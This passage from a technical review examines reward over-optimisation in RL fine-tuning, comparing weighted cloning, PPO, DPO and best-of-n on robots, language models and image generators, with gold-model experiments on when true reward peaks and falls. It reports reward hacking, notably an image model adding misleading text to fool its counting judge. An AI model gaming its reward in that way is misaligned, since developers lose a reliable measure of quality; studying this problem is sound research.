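The last two reasons also apply to language models, but the first depends on actions being numbers that a policy can average or push further in some direction. The policy gradient in this experiment differentiates through Q to find which way to change an action, whereas the ones that train language models, such as REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, use only the scores of sampled responses. The experiment's rewards also did not come from human preferences.

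### Whether the robots over-optimised

The scores in the table are the returns the policies earned in simulation, not the values Q predicted. A policy that exploited errors in Q would therefore have scored lower, so these scores measure true quality better than many later comparisons do.

Park and colleagues tuned β, α and n separately for each combination of data sizes and reported the best result. Their results therefore show how well each method can do at a good setting, but not how much over-optimisation harms it. Tuning this way also requires a measure of true reward, which developers often lack in RLHF.

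Another of their experiments suggests that some of these policies had optimised Q too little. They took fully trained policies and, while the robot was running, moved each action a small step in the direction that increased Q. This improved the true return on many of the eight tasks they tried.

They advised practitioners never to use weighted cloning, but some robotics developers have used it, including Hu and colleagues in 2025 and Larchenko in 2026.

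### A control for benchmarks that barely test the reward

When the reward in such an experiment is learned from preferences, replacing it with zero is a useful control. Every advantage then becomes zero, so every weight becomes exp(0) = 1 and advantage-weighted regression reduces to plain behaviour cloning. If the policy performs about as well as with the learned reward, the benchmark provides little evidence about the reward model or about how training used it.

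A constant reward other than zero is a less reliable control. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a reward of 1 per step makes longer episodes more valuable, so the robot learns to balance without any information from people. With episodes of fixed length, any constant gives the same result as zero.

The choice of update rule also matters less when the recorded actions are good. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the policy gradient beat weighted cloning by 5–11% on the kitchen and ordinary walker data, and by 42–105% on data from exploratory policies, which contain many poor actions. How a method uses Q matters more on such data because plain cloning does badly there.

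### Language models and the role of negative weights

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sorted methods for fine-tuning language models by whether a method samples from the current policy, whether it uses a sample for more than one update, and whether it lowers the probability of some responses, which they call a negative gradient.

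| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Yes | No | Yes |
| DPO and its relative IPO | No | – | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | No | – | No |
| Reward-weighted regression or training on the best of n, one fixed dataset | No | – | No |
| The same two methods with repeated sampling, and ReST | Yes | Yes | No |

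By these criteria, PPO and repeated reward-weighted regression differ only in the last column, the use of a negative gradient. Comparing them nearly isolates the effect of that gradient, although PPO also clips its updates.

The comparison used three kinds of task. The first was a toy problem in which a response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the exact reward was available during training. In the second, a language model had to produce responses of a particular length. The training signal came from a reward model learned from comparisons, while the true reward was based on the actual length. The third used ordinary instructions, with a large reward model acting as the human judge.

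The length tasks came in three versions. In the first, shorter was always better, so the reference policy rarely gave the best responses. The second had the same goal, but 95% of the responses in the comparisons were artificially shortened, which made them unlike the reference policy's output. In the third, the best length was the dataset's average of 203 tokens, which the reference policy often produced.

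Tajwar and colleagues report final results for PPO and repeated reward-weighted regression on three of these problems:

| Task | PPO | Reward-weighted regression | PPO time | Regression time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem, rare best response (reward, higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 hours | 0.12 hours |
| Shortest response (tokens, lower is better) | 20.5 | 65.5 | 4.8 hours | 15.5 hours |
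| Shortest response, skewed comparisons (tokens) | 15.8 | 15.8 | 7.3 hours | 15.5 hours |

PPO did better than regression on two problems and matched it on the third. PPO's 45-token lead is less certain than it looks, because the reported spreads were 25 tokens for PPO and 37 for regression. Regression was much faster than PPO on the toy problem but took two to three times as long on the language tasks.

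DPO with fresh samples, ranked by the reward model, did better than both methods. It reached average lengths of 1 and 0 tokens on the two language tasks, in 0.4 hours each. Contrasting a good response directly with a bad one seems to use a batch more efficiently than PPO or regression does.

The clearest evidence for negative weights comes from an experiment by Tajwar and colleagues on the toy problem with a fixed dataset. They took a method that imitates the best of n responses and added only one term, which lowered the probability of the rejected responses. The policy then earned a much higher reward and roughly matched IPO, whether the best responses were rare or common under the reference policy. The negative term also moved the policy further from the reference policy in KL divergence, which is a drawback when the reward is a flawed proxy.

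### Fresh samples help both methods

Sampling frequency also affects the comparison. Tajwar and colleagues used batches of 64 for each update and varied how many responses they drew before sampling again, from 64 to 256 in the PPO runs. When shorter responses were better, fresher samples led to shorter responses and faster learning, especially with the skewed comparisons. REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression generally improved as well. When the goal was the average length, fresher samples made little difference to any of the three methods.

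The pattern also appeared with real instructions and Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, as the policy. Both REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression received higher scores from the simulated judge when they trained on fresher samples. An experiment that trains a policy gradient on fresh samples and weighted cloning on old ones therefore favours the policy gradient for a reason unrelated to the weighting.

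Reusing samples affected the two methods differently. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Training on the best of n worked better with two updates per sample than with one, but got worse with many more. PPO's clipping stops many outdated samples from affecting the gradient, while the cloning loss keeps pulling the policy back towards the distribution that produced them.

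### When supervised training is enough

In the task where average-length responses were best, fine-tuning on the preferred responses performed about as well as DPO, and no on-policy method did clearly better. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that supervised methods can be enough when the reference policy already produces good responses often. Sampling then finds those responses easily, and the policy needs to change only a little.

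They attribute the advantage of policy gradients in harder cases partly to speed, arguing that they shift probability between responses more aggressively. In the four-response example, however, cloning approached the target faster. These findings are compatible because the faster method can depend on the responses' current probabilities. Suppose two responses have the same current probability p, and target probabilities of 0.35 and 0.12. For a given step size, one exact cloning step separates their logits in proportion to 0.35 − 0.12, or 0.23, and one policy gradient step at β = 1 separates them in proportion to p log(0.35/0.12), or 1.07p.

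The policy gradient is therefore faster only if p is above 0.21. It quickly shifts probability among responses that the policy already gives often, but is slow to raise the probability of rare ones. Its success on tasks where good responses are rare probably comes more from repeated sampling and negative weights than from the speed of the exact gradient.

Negative weights can also shift probability to responses outside the data. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B with DPO on instructions, the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell, so the probability of other responses must have risen. With Mistral-7B and pairs of responses from models of different ability, the preferred responses did become more likely. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone raised the probability of both kinds with both models. Shifting probability outside the data may uncover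 better responses, but it may also favour responses for which nobody has checked the reward.

Tajwar and colleagues also compare their results with those from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark by Dubois and colleagues that simulates human feedback. They report that PPO and DPO performed best on it. ReST and similar methods, which repeatedly sample and then imitate, beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning but did worse than on-policy reinforcement learning. Supervised methods that draw no new samples, and only condition on the preference labels or weight examples by them, did not beat ordinary fine-tuning.

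The 2024 experiments used models that are small by current standards and did not vary the quality of the reward model. Length is also easy to learn from comparisons, so the reward model probably had few errors to exploit. Negative examples also helped in the 2025 experiment with the tapered method, but its rewards came from checking mathematical answers, so it can't show whether negative weights worsen over-optimisation of a learned reward.

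### Images: reward-weighted regression against policy gradient

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each of many steps. Both methods need the logarithm of the finished image's probability, or a substitute for it, but that probability has no simple formula.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) tested a different substitute for the log-probability in each method. Reward-weighted regression used the ordinary diffusion training loss, which is related to a bound on the log-probability. The policy gradient method, DDPO, treated each of 50 denoising steps as a separate action. Each step adds normally distributed noise to a computed average, so its probability is easy to calculate exactly.

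The experiments trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 to produce images that compress to small files, images that compress to large files, and images that score highly on an aesthetics model. The first two rewards were exact measurements of file size. The aesthetics model had learned from 176,000 human ratings, so that task was a form of RLHF.

DDPO achieved higher reward than regression on all three tasks for the same number of reward evaluations. Regression with exponential weights did about as well as a filter that kept the top tenth of images. At the listed setting, the exponential weights selected only weakly, giving an image that scored one unit higher just 22% more weight. But the much stricter filter also did worse than DDPO, which helps to rule out weak selection as the explanation for regression's lower reward.

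However, the two methods used very different training schedules. In each round, regression sampled 10,000 images and made 400 updates, while the better version of DDPO sampled 256 images and made four updates. After 50,000 images, regression had sampled from only five versions of the policy, and DDPO from about 195. DDPO performed better with fewer than half as many updates.

Black and colleagues tested whether stale samples explained the gap by making regression sample more often. Performance improved up to a point and then got worse, and regression did not catch up on any schedule. This is good evidence that stale samples were not the only problem, but the decline with frequent sampling could reflect overfitting to small batches. They kept 400 updates of 128 images in every round, which is about five passes over 10,000 images but would be 51 passes over 1,000. Reducing the number of updates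 along with the number of images would have been a cleaner test.

### The ordinary training loss returns

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Advantage Weighted Matching* that a method based on the ordinary diffusion loss can perform well, which suggests that the approximate log-probability was not why regression lost. Their method draws 24 images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, and multiplies each image's ordinary training loss by the resulting advantage.

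This is a policy gradient method, although its name suggests otherwise and it resembles weighted cloning. Images with below-average rewards get negative weights, and the method uses each batch for only one update before sampling new images from the policy. It differs from DDPO mainly in how it estimates the log-probability.

DDPO learns by comparing adjacent steps of the denoising process. Xue and colleagues proved that, apart from errors due to the finite step size, this is equivalent to ordinary diffusion training with a noisy image as the target instead of the clean one. Both targets are right on average, but the noisy one varies more, which slows learning without adding information. Halfway through their noise schedule, with steps one-twentieth of its length, the variance per coordinate is 12.1 with the noisy target and 4 with the clean one.

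The paper compares its method with Flow-GRPO, a later descendant of DDPO, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Reaching comparable accuracy at rendering text took 416 GPU-hours with Flow-GRPO and 22 with the new method. For PickScore, a learned model of human preferences, the figures were 956 and 28. On FLUX, another image model, the new method was seven to nine times as fast.

These results make the approximate log-probability a less likely reason for the failure of regression in 2023, because the ordinary diffusion loss works very well with fresh samples and signed weights. The comparison is indirect, though, since the two papers used different base models and baselines. Neither paper tested changing only the sign of the weights.

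The main results use the same scores that the method trained on, so the speed-up doesn't show whether the images became better by any other standard. The KL penalty also didn't limit the policy's total distance from the original model. Xue and colleagues measured the penalty from a moving average of the recent policy, so it only slowed each change.

### The same reward model with different trainable parts

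In *Diffusion Controller*, Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) compared a reward-weighted loss with PPO, again on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Both methods used HPS v2, a learned model of human preferences for images, as the reward. The weighted method generated new images every two updates, so its samples were much fresher than those used for regression in the 2023 experiment.

They repeated the comparison with different trainable parts. LoRA adds small trainable matrices inside the image model, while a side network leaves the image model unchanged and corrects its output at each step. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which HPS v2 scored the trained model's image above the original model's.

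| Trainable part | Reward-weighted loss | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Their side network | 68% | 70% |
| A simpler side network | 51% | 52% |
| LoRA | 61% | 90% |
| LoRA and their side network, trained together | 66% | 94% |
| LoRA and their side network, trained separately | 71% | 93% |

PPO's advantage was large with LoRA and almost disappeared with a side network alone, so an experiment with only one of these designs would have been misleading about how much the choice of update matters. The side network may have been unable to represent the changes that gave PPO its highest scores. Another possible reason is that Yang and colleagues tried several strengths for the side network after training and reported the best win rate, which helped the weighted loss more. The LoRA-only comparison isn't affected by this adjustment.

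The weighted loss may also have used an extreme setting. With the parameters that Yang and colleagues list, its weight for an image is

(1 + r̂ − b)^2000

where b is the average reward of the first batch. An image that scores 0.001 above b gets about seven times the weight of an image that scores exactly b. For a difference of 0.01, the factor is over 400 million. Unless the scores in a batch were very close together, one or two images would have supplied nearly all of the training signal. PPO's lead with LoRA may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of temperature for its competitor, although they did test other settings.

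Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA on images that people had preferred reached a win rate of 58%, so the reward-weighted loss added only three percentage points. But HPS v2 supplied the training reward for both reward-based methods and also scored the results, so PPO's win rate above 90% shows that it was very good at raising HPS v2's scores. People judged some of the PPO images, but they were comparing versions with different trainable parts, not the two training methods.

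### What happens past the best checkpoint

The image experiments also show that a reward curve can be misleading. When the goal was large compressed files, DDPO eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognisable content, which earned a high reward because noise is hard to compress. DDPO gained this reward faster than regression did, so it also moved faster towards useless images.

A learned reward failed in a different way. Black and colleagues asked for specific numbers of animals and checked the images with a model that describes pictures. DDPO learned to add text that resembled the requested number. One image showed eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas", and the text led the describing model to identify six.

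They chose not to study over-optimisation systematically. For each method, they took their visual examples from the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated, which they identified by eye. This is a reasonable way to show what a method can do, but it doesn't show how quickly each method deteriorates afterwards or how much warning a developer would get.

The four-response example shows why the whole path matters. After ten exact steps at β = 1, the penalised policy gradient has an expected proxy reward of 1.38 and a true reward of 1.22. Cloning reaches the same proxy reward before its fifth step, but its true reward by then is only about 0.85, because it gained more of its proxy reward from the overrated response D. If D's proxy reward had been accurate, the two policies would have been equally good. Cloning also has a lower KL divergence from the reference policy at that proxy reward,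 about 0.21 nats compared with 0.29 for the policy gradient, so it would look better on a plot of proxy reward against either training steps or KL divergence.

Measuring this requires a second score that training does not use, recorded for both methods well past the peak. Black and colleagues did something similar for DDPO, but not for reward-weighted regression. They trained on a learned model of image preferences and also tracked the aesthetics model's score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetics score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations.

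## Experiments with a simulated judge

People could provide a second score to track a policy past its peak, but neighbouring points on the curve differ so little that each would need many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a *gold reward model*, a large fixed reward model whose score counts as the true reward within the experiment.

### The gold-model design

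The experiment has four steps:

1. The gold model scores two responses to the same prompt, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response.
2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these comparisons without seeing the gold scores.
3. Best-of-n sampling or PPO optimises against the proxy.
4. The gold model scores the resulting responses.

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues set aside 10,000 to check the proxies. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy's average score was zero.

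The paper includes a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected as n grew:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
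| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy no longer selected the right answer once the sample included another answer that it scored higher. On a single question the gold score changes erratically, but its average over many questions rises and then falls smoothly.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the initial policy by d = √KL(π‖π_ref). If R is the gain in gold reward, their curves are

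best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the temperature. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets the later decline.

For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

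For PPO, the slope of the gain is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the distance at the peak and about 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. It returns to its starting level at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. Drawing that many samples is impractical, so best-of-n avoids the worst of the decline in practice. PPO has no such limit. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under the PPO formula, a run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

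Small changes in the coefficients can also move PPO's peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to one third moves the peak from 20 nats to 55. A developer who fitted the curve to the early part of a run could badly misjudge when to stop.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The PPO formula is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start, but the alternatives either extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

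### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher gold reward and later peaks. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, a single value of α fitted every proxy, and β fell as the proxies grew. At one nat, log d is zero, so the formula gives a gain of α whatever β is. By this fit, a short, cautious PPO run would therefore gain nearly as much gold reward with a bad reward model as with a good one.

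More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons to 0.655. Gold reward rose substantially with the extra comparisons but did not change with the extra passes.

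Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this. Such a rule would be useful because held-out loss is easy to measure, but later experiments with other kinds of judge count against it.

Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. The experiments covered only two policy sizes, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

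### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their PPO runs. They also varied the penalty in runs with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. The curves for different penalties overlapped. A stronger penalty made a run settle closer to the initial policy, but its gold reward was the same as that of an unpenalised run at the same divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping.

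At a given KL divergence, runs with the penalty earned more proxy reward than runs without it, as the penalised objective is designed to achieve, but no more gold reward. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two scores.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the penalised and unpenalised runs must have reached different policies that happened to get the same gold score. Gao, posting as leogao, had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach a given divergence and that something odd happens during the extra steps. He was less confident in this finding than in the paper's others. It had appeared in other environments, but it depended on the training settings.

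PPO's clipping already slows the growth of KL divergence from the initial policy. This seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

If the result holds, a developer can save computation by dropping the penalty and stopping early. But the developer still has to choose when to stop, and the proxy reward can't show when because it keeps rising. Gold reward may also fail to measure other benefits of the penalty, such as variety in the policy's responses.

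### Best-of-n compared with PPO

PPO reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same rise in gold reward, and also for the same later decline. On a plot of gold reward against KL divergence, PPO therefore appears to improve and over-optimise more slowly. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each PPO update builds on the previous one, so the divergence accumulates. The plot therefore doesn't show that PPO is safer, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

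The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead. PPO starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it has to raise the proxy further to match best-of-n's early gold reward. It then peaks at a higher gold reward. By this measure, best-of-n would be better for light optimisation, and PPO would be better if the developer can stop near the peak.

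*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also found that best-of-n's true reward eventually fell as n grew. This happened even in a test where the proxy matched the true reward everywhere except at the extreme high end of the scores, because best-of-n selects the sample with the highest proxy score.

### What the best-of-n curve implies for cloning

Gao and colleagues did not train a cloned policy, but their best-of-n results apply to one in the ideal case. A policy that reproduced best-of-n output exactly would have the same proxy reward, gold reward and KL divergence as best-of-n. After one round of perfect cloning, its gold reward would therefore lie on the curve d(α − βd) and would peak at a far lower KL divergence than PPO's.

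Repeated rounds of cloning the best of n samples move along that curve quickly. The best of n draws has a rank below u with probability uⁿ. If a policy learns this distribution exactly, the best of n draws from the new policy has a rank below u with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, which matches best-of-n² from the original. After k rounds, the policy matches best-of-nᵏ. Four rounds of best-of-16 are thus equivalent to best-of-65,536, just beyond the largest n in the experiment, but take only 64 samples per prompt. The number of samples required keeps ordinary best-of-n away from the steep part of the decline, and cloning removes that limit.

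A real network won't copy best-of-n exactly. It might fail to reproduce rare flukes, which would reduce over-optimisation. It might also learn a general tendency from them, such as writing longer answers, and apply it to prompts where it does harm. Finding out which effect is larger requires training a cloned policy.

### Cloned policies that researchers have trained

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained such a policy and tracked it alongside PPO and best-of-n. They simulated human labellers with a panel of 13 annotators, made by giving different prompts to several language models, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. A reward model learned from comparisons on 10,000 instructions. The cloned policy used expert iteration, which generates best-of-n responses to new instructions and fine-tunes on them. The panel then compared each method's responses with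 those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time:

| Method | Simulated win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy (LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned) | 36.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% |
| PPO | 46.8% |

The cloned policy achieved about three-fifths of the gain from best-of-1,024. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it is unclear whether PPO or best-of-n did better, but PPO's lead over cloning is more substantial.

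Dubois and colleagues also tested beyond the peak in win rate by using more PPO steps and more samples for best-of-n and expert iteration. Across the three methods combined, win rates rose with proxy reward up to a point and then fell. They did not estimate a separate peak for the cloned policy, so this experiment doesn't show whether cloning over-optimises sooner than PPO at the same proxy reward.

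*Back to Basics* (2024) compares RAFT, which clones the top-ranked response, with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE in which the baseline for each response is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The experiment added random noise to the reward during training and measured the original reward, which in effect served as the gold score. With noise of standard deviation 3 or 5, RAFT lost much more of the original reward than RLOO did.

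RLOO probably has an advantage here because it averages over many samples. If every score gets fresh noise with a mean of zero, the noise cancels and the expected policy gradient is unchanged. Picking the top-ranked response does not average the noise away. If true scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the selected response has on average only 32% of the advantage it would have had without noise. But a learned reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same response, so its errors don't cancel for either method, and RLOO's advantage may be much smaller with such a model.

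RAFT also performed poorly with the KL penalty. At a temperature of 0.1, the two methods ended at the same KL divergence, but RLOO earned more reward. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and moved further from the reference policy.

*BOND* (2024), a more sophisticated form of cloning, uses fresh samples to train a policy to match the whole best-of-n distribution. It reports a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for efficiency but weak evidence about over-optimisation, because penalised PPO also earned more proxy reward at a given KL divergence in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and its gold reward was no higher.

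For image models, *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) argues that supervised training towards a fixed target policy is more robust to over-optimisation than PPO. But fixing the target does not protect against over-optimisation if the target is π* and the proxy overrates some responses, as it does D in the four-response example. Cloning could then be more robust only if it failed to learn part of the target, or if the samples never included the overrated responses.

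### Direct preference methods

Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, that use the same log-probability ratios. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that is smallest at a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses. SLiC uses a loss that becomes zero once the margin is large enough.

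The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries at seven temperatures for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate was used in place of gold reward. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. The runs with the loosest constraint peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data and then deteriorated.

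The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected over-optimisation. In DPO, however, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit of a larger model comes from better reward modelling.

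The PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, did about as well. The data therefore confirm that the win rate rises and then falls, but not which formula describes it better. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 points, which is too large to distinguish two similar curves.

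Offline DPO never uses a reward model to score new responses, so its decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons do not fully determine the policy. In the four-response example, suppose the data compare only A, B and C. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratios between their probabilities, so a policy could divide all three by ten and give the remaining probability to D without changing the loss. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

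Weighted cloning on a fixed dataset is less exposed to this problem because its loss falls as the sampled responses become more probable, so moving probability to D would increase the loss. The experiment shows that offline training alone doesn't prevent over-optimisation, but the mechanism is specific to methods that only compare responses.

Length explained part of the behaviour, especially in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the decline. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of a policy's implicit reward on held-out comparisons had no discernible relationship with the win rate.

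### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to look for one, guided by their theorem that the possible gain grows no faster than √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model.

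For the test, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and varied n up to that number. They recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n, and then fitted curves of the form a + b f(M). For the smallest proxy, R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, was as follows:

| Form of f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
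| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It can't separate √(log M) from log M for this proxy, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. The two are hard to separate because their curves have nearly the same shape over the tested range. If they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests did favour √(log M).

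Both forms predict steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons would add only about a tenth of the gain from the 500-fold increase. The predictions differ more for larger increases, and a hundred times as much data would add 59% of that gain under √(log M) and 74% under log M.

They also replaced best-of-n with the exponential weights that weighted cloning uses, applied to the same 8,192 responses. The peaks followed nearly the same law, with an R² of 0.991 for the smallest proxy. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to tracking the gold reward of weighted cloning's target.

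But Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, so their results don't account for imperfect imitation, memorised samples or the drift to new responses that makes policy gradient training risky. They also identified the peak using the gold model, which a real developer can't consult.

The number of prompts and the length of training also grew with M. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Each proxy made one pass through its data in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a wider range of prompts or from longer training. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less than the fitted curve predicts.

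### Language models as proxy and gold judge

Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead of a reward model that outputs only a number. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with such judges, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. For the proxies, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the gold judge's scores from 0 to 9. They trained the policies with GRPO.

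When the proxies gave a mark directly, proxy reward again rose while gold reward fell. Training against proxies that reasoned before giving a mark led to very high gold reward. The gold judge gave higher marks to a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge than to one trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason. Like Gao and colleagues, they found no benefit from a KL penalty and left it out.

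Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for creative writing. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, and trained policies by DPO on fresh pairs of responses. Judges that answered directly produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

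The most likely explanation is how each team built its judges. In both experiments, the more successful proxies resembled the gold judge. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned, and their reasoning proxies learned from its written reasoning, which was essential. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered directly, and their reasoning proxies learned only from its verdicts. So neither experiment shows that reasoning or answering directly is better in general.

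Some of Raychev and colleagues' other results support the earlier work. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, enlarging the direct-answer judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak from 1,488 to 1,719, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. Their results on policy size are harder to reconcile with that work. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end, around step 460. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference, but they measured the peak in KL divergence, and a larger policy could reach the same divergence at its peak in fewer steps.

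Accuracy on a fixed test again predicted policy quality poorly. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, yet training against the earlier version produced the better policy. This counts against the idea that proxies with equal held-out loss are equally robust.

Over-optimisation also occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), gold reward on medical questions unlike those in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward climbed to 72%. On science questions, gold reward fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

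### The limits of a simulated judge

Gao distinguishes three gaps between what a policy learns and what people want. The reward model becomes less reliable on unfamiliar responses, it doesn't capture its training data perfectly, and the data don't perfectly reflect human intentions. Researchers can use a gold model to measure the effects of the first two gaps, but the third is absent from these experiments because the gold model's scores are defined as the intention. When announcing the paper, Gao suggested that most of the difficulty plausibly lies in this third gap.

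These experiments therefore cannot detect an error that the proxy and the gold model share. If the gold model in the four-response example also gave D a score of 5, training would drive the policy towards D and the experiment would count as a complete success. This happened on a small scale with the riddle, where the gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, so the answer chosen from 30,000 samples counted as better than the one chosen from 10. Shared errors are more likely when both models come from the same family, as they did for Gao and colleagues and for Raychev and colleagues.

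A simulated judge may also be too consistent. Dubois and colleagues compared their noisy panel with a single GPT-4 prompt, whose labels matched the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as another person's did. When that prompt was used for both the training labels and the evaluation, over-optimisation did not occur, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. With human labels, over-optimisation occurred and best-of-1,024 had no such lead. They attribute the difference to the variability of human labels, which makes the proxy worse. Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels and still saw the gold score decline, but their proxies were smaller than the gold model. With noisier labels, the gold score might have peaked sooner.

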